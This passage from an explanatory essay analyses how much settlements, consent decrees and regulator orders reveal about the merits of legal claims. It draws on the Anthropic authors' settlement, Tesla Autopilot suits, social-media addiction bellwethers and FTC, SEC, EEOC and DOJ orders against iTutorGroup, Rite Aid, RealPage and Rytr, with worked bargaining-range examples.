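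Each side's public statement stressed what favored it. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, as saying that the company settled after a "landmark ruling" that training on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". The authors' lead lawyer, Justin Nelson, called the deal the largest known copyright recovery in history. The statements are compatible, but Sridhar's overstates the ruling's authority. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and this one never reached an appeals court. Anthropic's lawyers argued in July 2025 that the ruling conflicted with one by another judge in the same district.

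### Whether the sum was too small

The court received 54 objections or comments. Many complained that $3,000 was too little for a claim that could be worth $150,000. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied in the final approval order that these objectors had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial. The class could have lost and received nothing, or won and faced years of appeals, and some courts doubt that the Constitution allows enormous statutory awards to a large class.

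The objectors had a reasonable argument about willfulness, which the authors needed to prove to get more than $30,000 a book. When the Pirate Library Mirror became available, Anthropic's co-founder messaged colleagues "just in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that the library had copied. A jury that read those messages might have awarded far more than $750 a book. If the chance of liability was 90 percent, the settlement was worth less than the expected award at trial only if the jury would have awarded an average of more than about $3,450 a book. Nobody knows whether it would have, because no jury has ever set statutory damages for half a million books.

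The claims rate does not answer the question either. Sridhar said the company was pleased that more than 91 percent had claimed their share, and the judge called the response overwhelmingly favorable. But an owner who neither filed a claim nor opted out could get nothing and would still lose the right to sue, while an owner who opted out had to find a lawyer and start a new case. For an author with one ordinary book, claiming the money was the sensible choice even if the sum seemed insulting.

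Some of the anger was unrelated to the size of the fund. Writer Beware describes authors' complaints about splitting the money equally with their publishers. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the judge declined to hear because the settlement does not affect their claims.

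Owners of only 1,802 books, fewer than four in a thousand, opted out in time, and some of them have filed their own lawsuits. Anthropic got their books in the same way as the others, so a verdict would come close to showing what the settled claims were worth, which is almost never known after a settlement. It would not be an exact measure, because people who opt out probably own more valuable books or have better evidence than the average class member.

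### Class certification and "blackmail settlements"

Before the class was certified on 17 July 2025, the plaintiffs could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages, or $150,000 for each of the six books of theirs that Anthropic had pirated. Certification raised the maximum to $72 billion for the books on the final list, but it did not change the evidence about any one book. While the size of the class was still uncertain, Anthropic's lawyers had multiplied $150,000 by five million books, which gives $750 billion.

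In 1973, Judge Henry Friendly used the term "blackmail settlements" for the deals that can follow when a court certifies a class. The best-known version of the argument is in a 1995 opinion by Richard Posner, who had helped develop the theory of settlement before becoming a judge. People with hemophilia had caught HIV from blood products and wanted to sue the manufacturers as a class. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials. Posner thought that, given this record, they should not have to stake their survival on a single jury or settle to avoid doing so.

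Anthropic (2025) made the same argument when it asked Alsup to pause the case. It called the certification a likely "death-knell situation" in which it might have to settle however strong its defense was. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the order put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle. The industry groups TechNet (2025) and NetChoice (2025) filed briefs in support. Authors Alliance (2025) did too, although many of its members were probably in the class. It feared that a forced settlement would leave the legal questions about AI and authors' rights unanswered, and the settlement did leave them unanswered.

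Suppose, for example, that a company worth $20 billion faces thousands of claims that total $10 billion, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If it fights them in separate, unrelated trials, it will lose about a tenth of them and pay close to $1 billion. In a class trial, it has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole $10 billion. The average loss is still $1 billion, but a company whose aversion to risk falls as its wealth rises would pay up to about $1.3 billion to settle.

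If the claims totaled $18 billion and the chance of liability were 10 percent, the average loss would be $1.8 billion, but the company would pay up to $4.1 billion to settle. An outsider who divided that payment by the total claims would put the chance of liability at 23 percent. Certification can therefore make a weak claim look more than twice as strong as it is, but only when the total claims approach everything the company has.

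Critics of the blackmail argument say that Congress set the damages and a class action only lets people collect them. Without a class, most of these claims would have brought in nothing, because no lawyer would take on a company like Anthropic over one book that might earn $750. Settlements would then be too low for strong and weak claims alike. Alsup made this point in the certification order, where he wrote that without a class, a company could gain impunity by copying more. He added that the appeals court forbids judges to refuse a class on the ground that the potential damages are enormous.

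The example also exaggerates the risk when all the claims depend on the same question. The hemophilia cases differed from patient to patient, but Anthropic downloaded every book in much the same way. If an appeals court had ruled in one author's suit that the downloading was illegal, courts in that region would have had to follow the ruling in later cases, so separate trials would not have spread the risk much. Shareholders who own stakes in many companies have little reason to pay extra to avoid a risk at one of them, although its managers and staff do.

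A defendant that loses a trial usually has to post a bond to appeal without paying the judgment first. A bond of tens of billions of dollars might have been impossible for Anthropic, so it could have had to pay before any higher court reviewed the verdict. According to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025), the class of authors told the appeals court that an agreement capped the bond at $5 billion, which weakened the claim that a verdict would ruin the company. The cap is a fair answer to the concern about the right to appeal, but $5 billion is still more than three times the $1.5 billion settlement.

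Anthropic settled 39 days after certification. The copyright lawyer Avery Williams, commenting on the certification order in The Recorder, had said the potential damages might soon give Anthropic a reason to settle. But Alsup's June ruling against the pirated library came only 24 days before certification, so the timing does not establish which of the two had more effect. Certification gives defendants a reason to settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so a settlement after certification is weaker evidence of merit than one before it. The June ruling is better evidence than either the certification or the settlement because it addressed the piracy claim directly.

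### Settlements that buy a license

Under the terms that Alsup summarized, class members gave up only their claims about copying before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims about what Claude writes or about Anthropic's later conduct. Anthropic got no right to use the books in future, so the $1.5 billion does not include a fee for new material.

Several music cases have ended differently, with settlements that included licenses. In June 2024, the big record companies sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from written requests, for training on their recordings. Universal Music Group settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group settled with both companies the next month. Under the licenses, the AI companies would build new services on authorized music.

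When a settlement includes a license, the payment covers both the past claim and future use. Suppose an AI company pays a label $50 million in a settlement that includes a five-year license. If the company would have paid $45 million for the license anyway, only $5 million is for past use of the recordings. If the license was worth $20 million, the past claim brought $30 million. An outsider cannot separate the two amounts without a market price for similar licenses. A label with a strong case can still demand better terms. But a company that was certain it had done nothing wrong might also sign, because it wants new songs, the artists' cooperation and an end to the dispute.

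The dispute over Google Books shows how misleading such an offer can be. Google scanned millions of library books without permission, and authors and publishers sued. Google offered a settlement that would have paid for each book and released claims about future uses. A judge rejected the deal in 2011 because it covered too much future conduct. The highest payment it proposed per book was roughly a tenth of what Anthropic's settlement pays, according to the preliminary approval opinion. The authors' case continued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court decided that the scanning was fair use. Google had been willing to pay to settle a claim that it later defeated, probably in part because the settlement would have given it valuable new rights to sell books.

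Licensing deals can still affect other cases. One of the four factors in fair use is harm to the market for the work, and authors argue that unlicensed training destroys a market for training licenses. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that copyright does not entitle authors to it. A judge who disagreed could treat a growing number of licenses as evidence that AI companies will pay for training data and that authors lose money when companies use their work without paying. Rule 408 might keep out licenses companies signed to end a lawsuit, but it would not cover the many they signed without one.

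## Defendants who face many similar suits

Anthropic settled nearly half a million copyright claims with one agreement. Companies sued over injuries can seldom do this, because the facts differ from person to person and courts are reluctant to treat such claims as a class. They face the claims one at a time, and each result affects what the next plaintiff demands. A company may therefore settle one claim and fight another more because of its other pending cases than because of the claims themselves.

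### Galanter's repeat players

In *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, such as insurers, which are in court all the time, and one-shotters, such as an injured driver who will probably never sue again. A one-shotter cares about the money in her own case. A repeat player also cares about any rule the court might set, because that rule will apply to its later cases. Galanter therefore expected repeat players to settle cases likely to produce unfavorable precedents and litigate those likely to produce favorable ones. One-shotters would accept these settlements, since they lose nothing by trading a possible precedent for a certain payment. Over time, precedents would favor repeat players even if every judge was fair.

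*Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?*, a later article on Galanter's work, adds that a repeat player may refuse to settle because settling could raise the next demand, much like a company that never pays weak claims. Twenty-five years after Galanter wrote, scholars still disagreed about how much any of this matters in litigation.

The arithmetic of the bargaining range makes his argument more exact. Suppose a family sues a company that has 3,300 similar claims waiting. A win would bring the family $6 million (J), and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If the company loses, the other claimants will hold out for an average of $100,000 more each, which costs it $330 million (L). If it wins, they will settle for $100,000 less each, which saves it $330 million (W). With P as the chance that the company loses, the most it would pay to settle is:

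ceiling = P × J + Cd + P × L − (1 − P) × W

The family's floor is still P × J − Cp, because the other claims are not its concern. In millions of dollars:

| Chance that the company loses | Family's floor | Company's ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | −129.2 | Trial |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | Settlement possible |
| 70% | 3.2 | 137.2 | Settlement possible |

At a 30 percent chance of losing, the company would turn down a settlement that cost it nothing, because it wants the verdict. At 70 percent, it would pay more than twenty times what the family could win. It starts settling cases instead of trying them when its chance of losing reaches roughly W / (L + W), which here is one half. If a loss would raise the price of the other claims three times as much as a win would lower it, the company starts settling at about 25 percent and pays off many claims that it would probably have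 defeated. No chatbot company had lost an injury case as of late October 2026, and a company with that record may be in this position, since the first verdict against it can bring in people who would not otherwise have sued.

### What a trial loss adds

If a company tries only the cases it expects to win, its losses are more informative than its wins. Suppose an outsider thinks the company's defense is equally likely to be good or bad. The company would lose 30 percent of its cases with a good defense and 60 percent with a bad one, so the outsider estimates that a typical claim has a 45 percent chance of succeeding. The company takes its best case to trial, one that it would lose 10 percent of the time with a good defense and 40 percent of the time with a bad one. If it loses, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the defense is bad rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the estimate for a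 typical untried claim rises to 54 percent. If it wins, the estimate for a typical untried claim falls only to 42 percent.

The result depends on who chose the case:

| Who chose the case | Chance of a loss (good defense / bad defense) | Estimate for untried claims after a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 10% / 40% | 54% | 42% |
| A random draw | 30% / 60% | 50% | 41% |
| The plaintiffs | 60% / 90% | 48% | 36% |

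Whether the company or the plaintiffs choose the case for trial, the verdict moves the estimate by nine points if the side that chose it loses and by three if that side wins. Interpreting a verdict therefore requires knowing how the case was chosen.

There is little evidence that repeat defendants pick their trials this way. The asymmetric-stakes hypothesis predicts that the side with more to lose wins most trials, which is hard to test because court records do not show what each side had to lose. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) offers indirect evidence from more than 200,000 federal civil suits filed between 1986 and 1994. Suits brought by individuals went to trial more often than suits brought by corporations, and the individual plaintiffs won less often. The lower win rate fits the hypothesis, since a company often has more to lose than the person suing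 it, but the higher trial rate does not, because a defendant with more to lose should settle more often.

Eisenberg and Farber explain both findings differently. Few injured people sue (fewer than one in ten victims of malpractice or defective products, by their account), and those who do are the ones who mind litigation least. Such people will file weaker claims and take them to trial. Corporations vary less in their willingness to litigate, because they mostly sue when it pays. Galanter's theory could also explain the high trial rate, if companies refuse to settle with individuals in order to discourage other suits, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

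### Tesla's driver-assistance cases

Tesla has faced a series of suits over crashes of cars steered by Autopilot, a system that the driver has to supervise. California juries found for the company in two of these suits in 2023, the second over a driver's death. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled another suit on confidential terms with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his car steered into a highway barrier.

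The next case to reach a verdict concerned an April 2019 crash in Florida, described in 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the trade site Electrek. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

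Tesla had good reason to think it could win, because the driver had taken his eyes off the road. Its refusal of a $60 million settlement offer, which the plaintiffs' lawyers disclosed after the verdict, is consistent with that. If Tesla had expected a loss to cost $243 million, refusing would have made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below 25 percent, and lower still once it counted legal bills and the effect on other suits. Tesla more likely did not foresee punitive damages on that scale.

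The Benavides verdict is therefore close to the first row of the table above, a loss in a case the company was content to take to trial. It should raise an outsider's estimate of the other Autopilot claims by more than either of Tesla's 2023 wins lowered it. Its relevance to those claims depends on what the cases share. Each crash has its own driver and road, but several plaintiffs argue that Tesla's name for the system and its advertising led people to trust it too much, and a jury has now heard a version of that argument and held the company partly responsible.

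Tesla has kept settling suits since. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Tesla settled a suit in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system. In September it settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire truck blocking a lane of a California highway. The terms are confidential.

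Tesla won two trials in 2023, as Galanter would expect alongside the settlements. IT之家 overlooks those wins when it treats these deals as Tesla's usual practice of settling quietly just before a jury hears the case, with the Florida trial as the only exception. Galanter's theory does not explain every settlement, however. Tesla paid in Huang's case even though he had apparently been playing a game on his phone, so it could have blamed him much as it blamed McGee.

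The report also attributes the Mendoza settlement to a ruling by Judge Vince Chhabria, who let a fraud claim go forward, called the name "Autopilot" misleading and held that Elon Musk's public statements about the system could support a claim. But he ruled in May 2025, sixteen months before the settlement. The Florida verdict came between the two, and the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the settlement. The ruling and the verdict are better evidence about the Autopilot claims than the payment is.

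Tesla has appealed the Florida verdict. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw it out, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to roughly $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law. 快科技 also reports that a Florida state senator proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems, but the bill stalled in committee in March. A defendant facing many similar suits can seek a more favorable rule from a legislature as well as a court, though neither a bill nor a precedent would be of much use to a company with only one case.

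### The Los Angeles social-media trials

Suits against social-media companies are closer to the chatbot cases. In both, the plaintiffs say that a company designed a product that harmed a young person's mental health, and they attack the design because the law gives more protection to the content. Cause is also hard to determine in both, since many of the plaintiffs had other troubles. By June 2026, more than 3,300 addiction suits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,600 in federal court there, according to *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Courts handle this many claims by holding bellwether trials, a few test trials that help the two sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

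The first of these trials, in Los Angeles, involved a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. Snap and TikTok reached confidential settlements with her before the trial began, but Meta and Google did not settle. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent in how they designed and ran Instagram and YouTube, and in failing to warn of the danger to young users. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. The judge refused in June to set the verdict aside, and in July Meta appealed, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The sum is trivial to a company of Meta's size, but the appeal matters because the court might make a rule that applies to the other claims.

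No other bellwether had reached a verdict by early November:

| Test case | Meta | YouTube | TikTok | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. (verdict in March) | Lost | Lost | Settled | Settled |
| Kentucky school district (federal trial set for June) | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| R.K.C. (trial set for 27 July) | He dropped the claim | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| P.M-Y. (trial set for October) | She dropped the claim | She dropped the claim | Settled | She dropped the claim |
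| S.J. and K.D.B. (jury selection in late October) | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |

The four companies paid the Kentucky school district a combined $27 million. YouTube settled in June with R.K.C., a 16-year-old from Florida, and his lawyers said its decision to settle before facing a jury "speaks for itself". TikTok settled with him on 1 July and Snap on 20 July. Two days later he dropped his claim against Meta, the only remaining defendant (The Straits Times, *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case*, 2026). Meta said that it had paid him nothing and that the claims "never held up". His lawyers gave the overall success of the litigation and his dread of a trial lasting weeks as the reasons. In August a 15-year-old from New Jersey, P.M-Y., dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap. The companies said they had paid her nothing, and Meta added that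 her mental health condition began before she used social media (Claims Journal, *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial*, 2026).

Two teenagers remained for the autumn trial, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi, and the judge had combined their cases. Meta settled with S.J. in late October and with K.D.B. about a week later, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that the second deal came during jury selection. That deal left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, so there was no trial. *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (Bell, 2026) reports that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been due to testify.

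TikTok settled all five test cases, including those of the two plaintiffs who later dropped their claims against other companies, so its payments are almost no evidence about the strength of any one claim. Meta lost one test case, held out against two plaintiffs until they dropped their claims, and settled the other two. On Galanter's theory, Meta settled the claims it expected to lose, so its October settlements deserve more weight than TikTok's.

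But Meta's situation had also changed by October. In August it had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle similar claims by a group of states, only days after the trial began, according to Scripps News's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in teen social media addiction* (2026). A New Mexico jury had already ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms. Meta also had reason to avoid having Mark Zuckerberg testify again, because the jurors in K.G.M.'s case had not found him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. These were all reasons to settle that had nothing to do with what made two teenagers ill.

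### Plaintiffs' lawyers and judges also choose

Galanter's theory assumes that only the defendant thinks about later cases. An injured teenager has one case, but her lawyer may have hundreds. Emily Jeffcott represented R.K.C., P.M-Y. and one of the two October plaintiffs. Mark Lanier won the trial for K.G.M. and then led the October case. After Snap settled, he said "we will keep trying these cases", according to *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

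If a lawyer represented all 3,300 other claimants in the example and bargained for them as a group, their gains and losses would enter her floor exactly as they enter the company's ceiling:

floor = P × J − Cp + P × L − (1 − P) × W

The extra terms then cancel, and the two sides can settle at any P they agree on, as in an ordinary case. The company could no longer buy off a dangerous case cheaply, because the lawyer would know what the verdict was worth to her other clients. At a 30 percent chance of winning, the lowest settlement she would accept is about minus $131 million, so she would rather drop the case for nothing than try it. That may be what happened with R.K.C. and P.M-Y. A lawyer with thousands of clients has a strong reason to keep a weak test case away from a jury, and Meta had a strong reason not to pay to settle one.

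The dropped claims are therefore some evidence that those two cases were weaker than K.G.M.'s, but only limited evidence, because R.K.C. had already collected from three companies and had less to gain from a trial against the fourth. The lawyers' incentives also have limited influence, because a teenager who wants to accept a good offer can do so even if a verdict would help thousands of others.

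Judges can reduce the effect of these choices by picking the test cases themselves or drawing them at random, but neither method controls which cases reach a verdict. A defendant can remove a case by paying enough to settle it, and a plaintiff can remove one by dropping it. The Los Angeles court had three test cases ready for October, and none produced a verdict. Combining the last two made it harder for a defendant to avoid trial, since settling with one teenager would still have left it on trial against the other. Even so, a set of test cases that began as a fair sample can end with one verdict, in a case that neither side removed and that may be unusual.

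A verdict changes the price of every later settlement. Suppose lawyers on both sides valued a winning addiction claim at $2 million before March 2026 and at $6 million afterward. If both sides had the same trial costs and the plaintiff had a 40 percent chance of winning, the midpoint of the bargaining range would rise from $800,000 to $2.4 million, even though the plaintiff's illness and the app's design had not changed. A verdict can also make it easier to settle, because two sides that disagreed about what a jury would do now have an example.

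YouTube settled with R.K.C. three months after a jury found it negligent, and in the same month that the judge let the verdict stand. The settlement was probably in large part a response to that verdict, so anyone who had already raised their estimate of the addiction claims' merits in March had little reason to raise it further.

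## Consent decrees and orders won by regulators

A family suing over a chatbot usually files before it has seen the company's records. A government agency can demand the records first and quietly drop the matter if it finds nothing. An agency's order against an AI company is therefore better evidence of wrongdoing than most private settlements. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the agency's decision to bring the case rather than the company's decision to sign. The order is also better evidence of what the company did than of whether the law forbids it.

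### What the agency's choice of case adds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, begins a case only after deciding that its investigation points to a violation, according to its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026). Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency investigates 100 AI companies, 40 of which broke the law. It brings cases against 30 of those 40 and, because it misreads evidence or stretches the law, against 6 of the other 60. Then 30 of its 36 cases, or 83 percent, are sound before any company has responded. If 28 of the sound cases and 5 of the unsound ones end in a consent order, 85 percent of the orders rest on a sound case, so learning that a company signed raises the probability that the case against it was sound by less than two percentage points.

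The public often learns of a regulator's accusation and the resulting order on the same day. The FTC filed its complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid together with the proposed order, and the SEC opened and closed each of its two 2024 cases over false claims about AI in a single document. Anyone who raises their estimate of a claim's merit once for the accusation and again for the order is counting the same evidence twice.

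Nobody has measured how often agencies are right about AI companies. The FTC's standard for a consent order, "reason to believe", is low, and agencies also want precedents and publicity. A company that has agreed to sign will not challenge the complaint, so the agency's lawyers can include a legal theory they would hesitate to put before a judge.

As with the price of a private settlement, how much the signature adds depends on what the terms cost the company:

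lowest chance of losing at which signing pays = (cost of the terms − cost of fighting) / cost of losing

A company's signature on a consent order is better evidence that the claim has merit when the terms are burdensome and the company could have afforded to fight. A start-up that would lose $300,000 by accepting an order and spend $2 million fighting it would save money by signing even if it were certain to win. Suppose instead that a large company would lose $50 million by signing, or spend $10 million on a fight and lose another $100 million if defeated in court. Signing makes financial sense only if the company puts its chance of losing at 40 percent or more.

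### Simple facts and familiar law

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022. It alleged that the company had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the software had turned away more than 200 applicants. The best evidence in the complaint, as HR Dive describes it, came from an applicant whom the software rejected at once when she gave her real birth date. About a day later she reapplied with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

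iTutorGroup denied the allegations. In September 2023 a federal court in New York entered a consent decree under which the company paid $365,000, or at most about $1,800 for each rejected applicant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it also had to adopt anti-discrimination policies and stop asking for birth dates before a job offer. The repeated application makes the facts hard to doubt. The law was less certain, because the federal age-discrimination statute protects employees and not independent contractors. In the EEOC's release, its regional attorney Jeffrey Burstein argued that remote workers are employees if the company closely controls how they work, but no court decided whether these tutors were. The decree is also weak evidence about machine learning in hiring, since the alleged rule was a fixed age limit that a programmer could write in one line.

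In March 2024 the SEC accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of promising clients recommendations from AI that neither firm had developed, according to Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Thomson Reuters reports that both consented to orders finding that they had violated the federal law on investment advisers, "without admitting or denying" the findings. A contested case could easily have cost more than either penalty, so the payments provide almost no evidence of guilt. The accusation is credible because an investigator can check whether a firm has the model it advertises, and because the rule against lying to clients is much older than AI.

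The Rite Aid case combined detailed facts with a newer legal claim. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's release, the system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer with someone whose activity had taken place thousands of miles away, and it was more likely to be wrong in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods than in white ones. Employees acting on these matches followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families.

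Most of these claims concern events that leave records, so Rite Aid could have disproved any that were invented. The FTC argued that using such a system without testing it or training staff is an unfair practice, but no court ruled on that theory. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order, a claim that required no new theory. Rite Aid was going through bankruptcy, so it had little money or reason to fight.

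A federal judge entered the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid in February 2024. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, though it told the press that it disagreed with them, according to Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The order's "Findings" section covers only matters such as the company's address, the FTC's jurisdiction and the waiver of appeals. The SEC's orders against the two advisers did include findings that they had broken the law, although nobody had contested the evidence.

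The assurance that Texas obtained from Pieces Technologies in 2024 is weaker evidence than any of these orders, because the dispute was about a measurement that the public could not check. If the advertised rate of less than one severe error in 100,000 is per note, an auditor would have to find no severe errors in about 300,000 notes to be 95 percent confident in it. The state may therefore have meant only that Pieces had not tested enough to support its figure. According to Singer and colleagues, the agreement let Pieces either disclose how it calculated such figures or hire an outside auditor. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can end it after one.

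### RealPage and the Tunney Act

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department, joined by several states, sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential lease data to advise their competitors, that some features of the software tended to push rents up, and that RealPage had monopolized the market for such software.

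RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 and admitted nothing. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), its software may not use other landlords' private data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. The company may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases, and it must retrain existing models that don't comply. The decree lasts seven years, and a court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years.

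RealPage said that the decree's terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, and that it paid no penalty, as Common Dreams reported. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement, called the deal a sham, arguing that landlords can still fix prices with public data. No court has endorsed either claim. Because the department settled for limits on private data, it did not find out whether a judge would have ordered more or less.

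A judge reviewed the decree under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that allows a court to enter an antitrust decree with the federal government only after finding that it is in the public interest. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which the Act requires, lists what the judge must consider, including the effect on competition, whether the terms are clear and enforceable, the alternatives the government considered, and any public benefit from deciding the issues at trial.

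Even under that last factor, the judge in practice takes the complaint as given and asks whether the remedy is a reasonable response to it, not whether the case was strong. A federal appeals court held in 1995, in a case against Microsoft, that judges may not rewrite the complaint or reject a decree because they would have preferred a different one. The Justice Department benefits from this narrow reading, but since 2004 the Act itself has provided that a judge need not hear evidence. Approval of a decree is therefore no evidence that the accusation was true. The department said it avoided a trial because of the "time, expense, and uncertainty", which would apply to almost any case.

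The government received eight public comments on the RealPage decree and kept its position, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval on 19 May, but North Carolina told WSOC-TV that its own case was still active.

Landlords have been settling too, and one of them, Cortland, already had a proposed decree on file the day the department added the six landlords to the suit. In March 2026 the court approved a decree with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported, which is less than $9 for each apartment. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that in June another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for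 the same sum. The matching figures suggest that the first deal may have set the price of the second, regardless of the evidence against LivCor. In the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), LivCor "specifically denies" any wrongdoing and both sides call the outcome uncertain.

In July the Justice Department proposed a decree with a fourth landlord, Willow Bridge. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) lets the company use any software that meets the terms of the RealPage decree. A landlord can therefore sign, keep using RealPage's revised product and lose little. Each decree made the next easier to sign, so the five federal decrees in this lawsuit are not five independent signs that the government was right.

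### The order that the FTC took back

Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given users the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering a service that could generate large numbers of reviews without regard to accuracy was unfair. Rytr agreed never to offer any service for writing reviews or testimonials. It admitted no liability, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The FTC finalized the order on 16 December 2024, with commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

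On 22 December 2025 the FTC, with Ferguson now its chairman, set aside the whole order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which the FTC was to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners concluded that the facts in the complaint, which they did not dispute, did not show a violation of the law. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published one or that Rytr knew of any deception. The complaint also acknowledged that an honest customer could legitimately use the tool to get a first draft to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils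 and typewriters, since people can write false advertisements with those too.

The case shows that an order can depend on enforcement policy as well as on the strength of the claim. But the reversal does not prove that the original claim was bad. No judge reviewed the order or its cancellation, and the commissioners who cancelled it were carrying out a White House plan. The two commissioners' dissents in 2024 were a reason to lower an estimate of the claim's legal merits. The reversal added little for anyone who had read them, because the leading dissenter now ran the agency.

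Dissents are therefore worth checking, although their absence can mislead. The FTC voted 3–0 to bring the Rite Aid case, but it had no Republican commissioners at the time. The subject of an order also matters. When the commissioners cancelled the Rytr order, they wrote that they would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited a January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example. Two administrations have now backed cases about false AI claims, so an order over such claims is better evidence of a legal violation than one that punishes a toolmaker for what its customers might do. Other orders may still be set aside. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

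### Admitting, denying and keeping quiet

Critics have long objected to agencies letting companies settle without admitting anything. In 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a $1 billion fund of mortgage-linked securities, and the bank agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, refused to approve the deal because, he wrote, without proven or admitted facts he could not tell whether it was fair or in the public interest.

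In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York overturned Judge Jed Rakoff's refusal to approve a consent decree between the SEC and Citigroup. It held that a judge should check that such a decree is lawful and clear, resolves the claims in the complaint and does not result from collusion. The judge may not require the SEC to establish that its allegations are true, and the agency may decide to settle without admissions. The court said that parties compromise based on the value of the deal, the chance of a better one, the likely result of a trial and the cost of a trial. Of these, only the likely result of a trial directly concerns the merits.

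Rakoff's argument is strongest from the point of view of the public, which gets an order for hundreds of millions of dollars and no reliable account of what happened. But many companies would rather go to trial than make an admission that private plaintiffs could later use, so an agency that always insisted on one could bring fewer cases. Because admissions carry this risk, a company that does admit specific facts has given strong evidence against itself. The SEC can still negotiate for admissions but usually does not require them.

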